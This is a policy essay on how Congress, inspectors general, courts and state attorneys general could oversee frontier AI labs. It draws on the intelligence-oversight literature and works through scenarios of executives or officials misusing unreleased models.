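An overseer whom nobody can dismiss still has to notice problems. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described two ways for Congress to do this. By the definitions quoted in the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, Congress conducts a "police patrol" when it examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. It relies on a "fire alarm" when it gives citizens and interest groups ways to inspect an agency's decisions and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms isn't neglect, because alarms take less effort from Congress and leave the searching to people with a stake in the result.

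Oversight that relies on outsiders to raise an alarm works badly when the activity is secret. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, point out that few outsiders know enough about intelligence to raise one. They quote Bob Graham, who had chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the problems at Walter Reed, an army hospital. Newspaper reporters exposed those problems, but reporters cannot walk around a secret programme in the same way. An unreleased AI model has no customers to complain about it either, so the alarm would have to come from the lab's employees, its contractors or an embedded evaluator.

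Routine oversight of secret agencies has also been limited. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House intelligence committee in 2005, including closed ones, compared with 104 by the Foreign Affairs Committee. She warns that such counts miss the staff's phone calls and emails. They also miss the plans that officials drop because they fear a hearing.

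Later research qualifies the theory. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring, so Congress does more than wait for complaints. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed for it. The amount of oversight also depends partly on a committee's expertise and on how far it disagrees with the administration, so a committee may do less when the same party controls both.

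*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) shifted attention to what legislators can learn from patrols and alarms. That seems the right question for AI labs, because an alarm is of little use if nobody can check it. Neither the acting inspector general nor Mark Warner could fully check the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. An inspector who regularly samples a lab's logs could check an employee's complaint much faster than one who starts with no records.

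The four cases below assume that Congress has passed a notification law, put an inspector general in each lab and hired its own testers.

### A chief executive uses a model for politics

Suppose a chief executive uses an unreleased model to run a secret campaign against a state ballot measure that would regulate the company. The engineer who sets up the access would probably learn of it first. Within a day, the inspector and the congressional committee would get a notice with the executive's name and stated purpose. The inspector could then compare that purpose with the logs, tell the committee about any mismatch, and suspend the executive's access for seven days. A judge could extend the suspension, and the committee could subpoena the executive.

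The chain is most likely to break at the engineer, who may admire the executive or own a lot of the company's shares. More than 700 of OpenAI's staff took Sam Altman's side against the board in 2023. There may also be no engineer. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a lab replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, because managers decide that stricter ethical rules would harm productivity. Secret campaigning might be legal, so the system would do the work. It would be safer for the lab's access controls to send the notice automatically, whether a person or an AI system grants the access.

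Without a notification law, the engineer could still go to the company's board or a journalist. But no outside inspector would have a right to read the logs, and the executive could dispute the engineer's account.

### The White House and a lab work together

Suppose a presidential aide asks the lab for help with an election, and the lab's chief executive agrees. The engineer and the inspector would again find out early, and the notice would name the aide. The inspector could tell the committee's senior members from both parties, so the opposition would know within about a day.

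The difficulty is finding someone willing to act. The commerce secretary could stop the model, and the attorney general would decide whether to prosecute, but both work for the president. The federal testing centre also belongs to the executive branch. That leaves the inspector's power to order a seven-day suspension, a judge who could extend it, and hearings if the opposition controls a chamber of Congress. The aide could also press the lab to dismiss the inspector. The outside body that must approve a dismissal should be a court, because a president could pressure a federal agency into agreeing.

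Democrats will be able to hold such hearings from January 2027. AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* names Elon Musk, who controls the AI lab xAI and used to advise Trump, among the possible targets of their investigations. It does not suggest that he misused a model. But he has had influence in both a lab and the White House, so a committee that questioned only officials or only companies could miss part of what someone in his position did.

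### The governing party leaves out the opposition

If an administration briefs only its own party about a model, members of the opposition may learn of the briefing from a colleague or a reporter. They can protest in public and write to officials, but they cannot make anyone answer. Grossman and Simon give an example from George W. Bush's presidency. Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on a House oversight committee, asked how the administration had handled claims about African uranium. He got a response only after the Republican majority sent its own letter.

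A member of the governing party can do more. Republican Senator Mike Rounds complained to the White House after a briefing on the boat strikes excluded Democrats, and members of both parties later saw the legal opinion. But the opposition shouldn't have to rely on a sympathetic member of the governing party.

A notification law would help because labs would send each notice to both parties at the same time. The administration could no longer exclude the opposition just by not inviting it. If a lab left someone out, the inspector could spot the missing recipient in its records. But the opposition still couldn't issue a subpoena to make the lab comply. Congress could fix this by letting the senior member from either party ask a judge to order compliance. The law would need to state this right explicitly. Germany's G10 Commission went to court for the NSA's search terms and lost because it had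 no standing to sue.

### An agency keeps its findings to itself

Suppose the NSA tests a new model before release and finds that the model can break into widely used software. The agency leaves this out of its report because it wants to exploit the software's flaws itself. Its testers could go to the agency's inspector general, who could tell the intelligence committees. The committees could question the director and threaten to cut the agency's budget.

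The chain could fail at the director, through whom many of the inspector's reports pass, or at the president, who could dismiss the inspector. It could also fail in hearings, because members who don't know what the model can do won't know what to ask. Mike DeWine, a former senator quoted by Grossman and Simon, said of intelligence agencies that "you have to ask the right questions".

The best remedy would be for Congress to have its own testers. If they tested the same model and found a hacking skill missing from the NSA's report, the committee could ask the NSA about that skill. The omission might be an honest mistake, because two teams can easily get different results from the same model. The lab's record of the NSA's tests would help the committee find out whether the NSA had missed the skill or deliberately left it out.

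### What the overseers have in common

Within days of returning to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general and all three Democratic members of the PCLOB. He has also dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions, according to the Congressional Research Service. A faction that controls the presidency can therefore capture inspectors, boards and testing centres together. Judge Reggie Walton, who ruled for the PCLOB's members, warned that without protection from dismissal the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Forethought lists government oversight among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, which looks too optimistic for any overseer inside the executive branch.

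A shared source of information can mislead several honest overseers, as the FBI's applications misled four judges in the Carter Page case. The recipients of a lab's notices would likewise all rely on the lab's account, unless some of them also used records of chip use, interviews with staff or their own tests.

Party control links overseers that are formally separate. A Senate majority chooses its committees' chairs and confirms inspectors and board members. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes called this the "separation of parties, not powers", because parties check each other more than the branches of government do. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) describes it as a breakdown of the original design, in which members of Congress would defend Congress's power against any president. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*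 argues that none of the notable separation-of-powers moments it describes would have happened if one party had controlled both Congress and the White House.

The legal scholar Elinson disagrees, arguing that divisions within parties matter a great deal and that opposition majorities have yet to mount a sustained defence of Congress's powers. The record of intelligence oversight partly supports him. The Senate's Russia inquiry stayed bipartisan while Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, and 20 House Republicans helped block Trump's preferred extension of Section 702. In Britain, Julian Lewis defied his own party to become chair of the intelligence committee. These exceptions depended on a few people willing to oppose their leaders, so counting on them would be unwise. The Democratic majorities of 2027 will be able to investigate, but Trump has promised to veto their bills.

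All five bodies in the first table also depend on Congress for money, and the president can veto spending bills. A party that controlled Congress and the presidency could cut off funding to all five without dismissing anyone.

Overseers can also come to share the views of the people they oversee. Supporters of term limits on the House intelligence committee say that rotation prevents this. Zegart doubts that this is why the limits exist, because Congress has never imposed them on the armed services committees. The limits also reduce the committee's expertise. Graham told her that when the Senate committee still had an eight-year limit, senators spent half of that time learning the basics. For AI, it may be better to let legislators stay on their committees and to rotate testers between labs every year or two.

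### Add a body or protect one?

Suppose three bodies oversee a lab, the president can remove all of them, and any one may report what it finds. As in the earlier example, a faction has a 30% chance of capturing each body separately, and there is a 20% chance that the president replaces every overseer he can. The probability that the faction silences all three is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³, or about 22%.

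If the president cannot remove one of the three, that body still has a 70% chance of staying independent when he replaces the others. The faction's chance of capturing all three falls to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3³, or 8%.

| Change | Chance that the faction silences everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add a fourth body that the president can remove | 21% |
| Protect one of the three existing bodies | 8% |
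| Add a fourth body that the president cannot remove | 7% |
| Protect two of the three existing bodies | 4% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A new oversight body helps a lot only if the president cannot remove it. Giving an existing body the same protection helps almost as much, without giving more people access to information they might leak.

Another drawback of having several overseers is that an agency or a lab can favour the one that knows least. Before the attacks of September 2001, about 17 congressional committees claimed some authority over intelligence, and the commission that investigated the attacks wanted one or two. Grossman and Simon report that intelligence officials much preferred dealing with the appropriations committees, which controlled the money but saw fewer of the secrets. Sending the same notice to every overseer would make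 such favouritism harder.

Protecting an overseer from dismissal by the president has become difficult since *Trump v. Slaughter*. Even the exception for the Federal Reserve survived by only five votes to four, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026). The article also raises the question of whether ordinary civil servants are still protected. If they aren't, a president could dismiss the federal testing centre's technical staff as well as its director. According to Lawfare, the opinion leaves room for arguments that the president's removal power now reaches junior officials and employees.

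Congress could create a special AI court, but the president might be able to remove its judges too. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) warns that the ruling's logic threatens judges on specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, who don't have lifetime appointments. It would be safer to give AI cases to ordinary federal judges, as Congress did for surveillance cases with the FISA court. Similarly, testers who work for Congress are safer from the president than testers in a federal department.

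### Four overseers who answer to different people

To cover the four cases, the combination probably needs at least these overseers:

- an inspector general in each lab, whom the lab can dismiss only with a judge's approval
- a congressional committee with its own testers, whose senior members from both parties receive every notice
- ordinary federal judges, who can enforce the notices and extend or cancel a stop
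- two state attorneys general from different parties, who receive notices of serious incidents and of anyone who gets a model without its safeguards.

The attorneys general are included mainly for periods when one party controls Washington. Neither the president nor Congress can dismiss them, and many are elected by their state's voters. They could investigate under state law even if the committee's majority refused to. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have already negotiated limits on OpenAI's restructuring. They would need secure offices and technical help, and sharing information with two more recipients would slightly raise the risk of a leak.

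A presidentially appointed board could still review how federal agencies use AI, and the Gang of Eight could still receive urgent warnings. But neither should be the only body that knows about a model, because a president can remove the board's members or decline to brief the eight.

A party that controlled Congress and the White House could still pass a law that cut the states out, as the original FRONTIER Act would partly do. But the party would have to do that in public, and the attorneys general could keep investigating until the law took effect.
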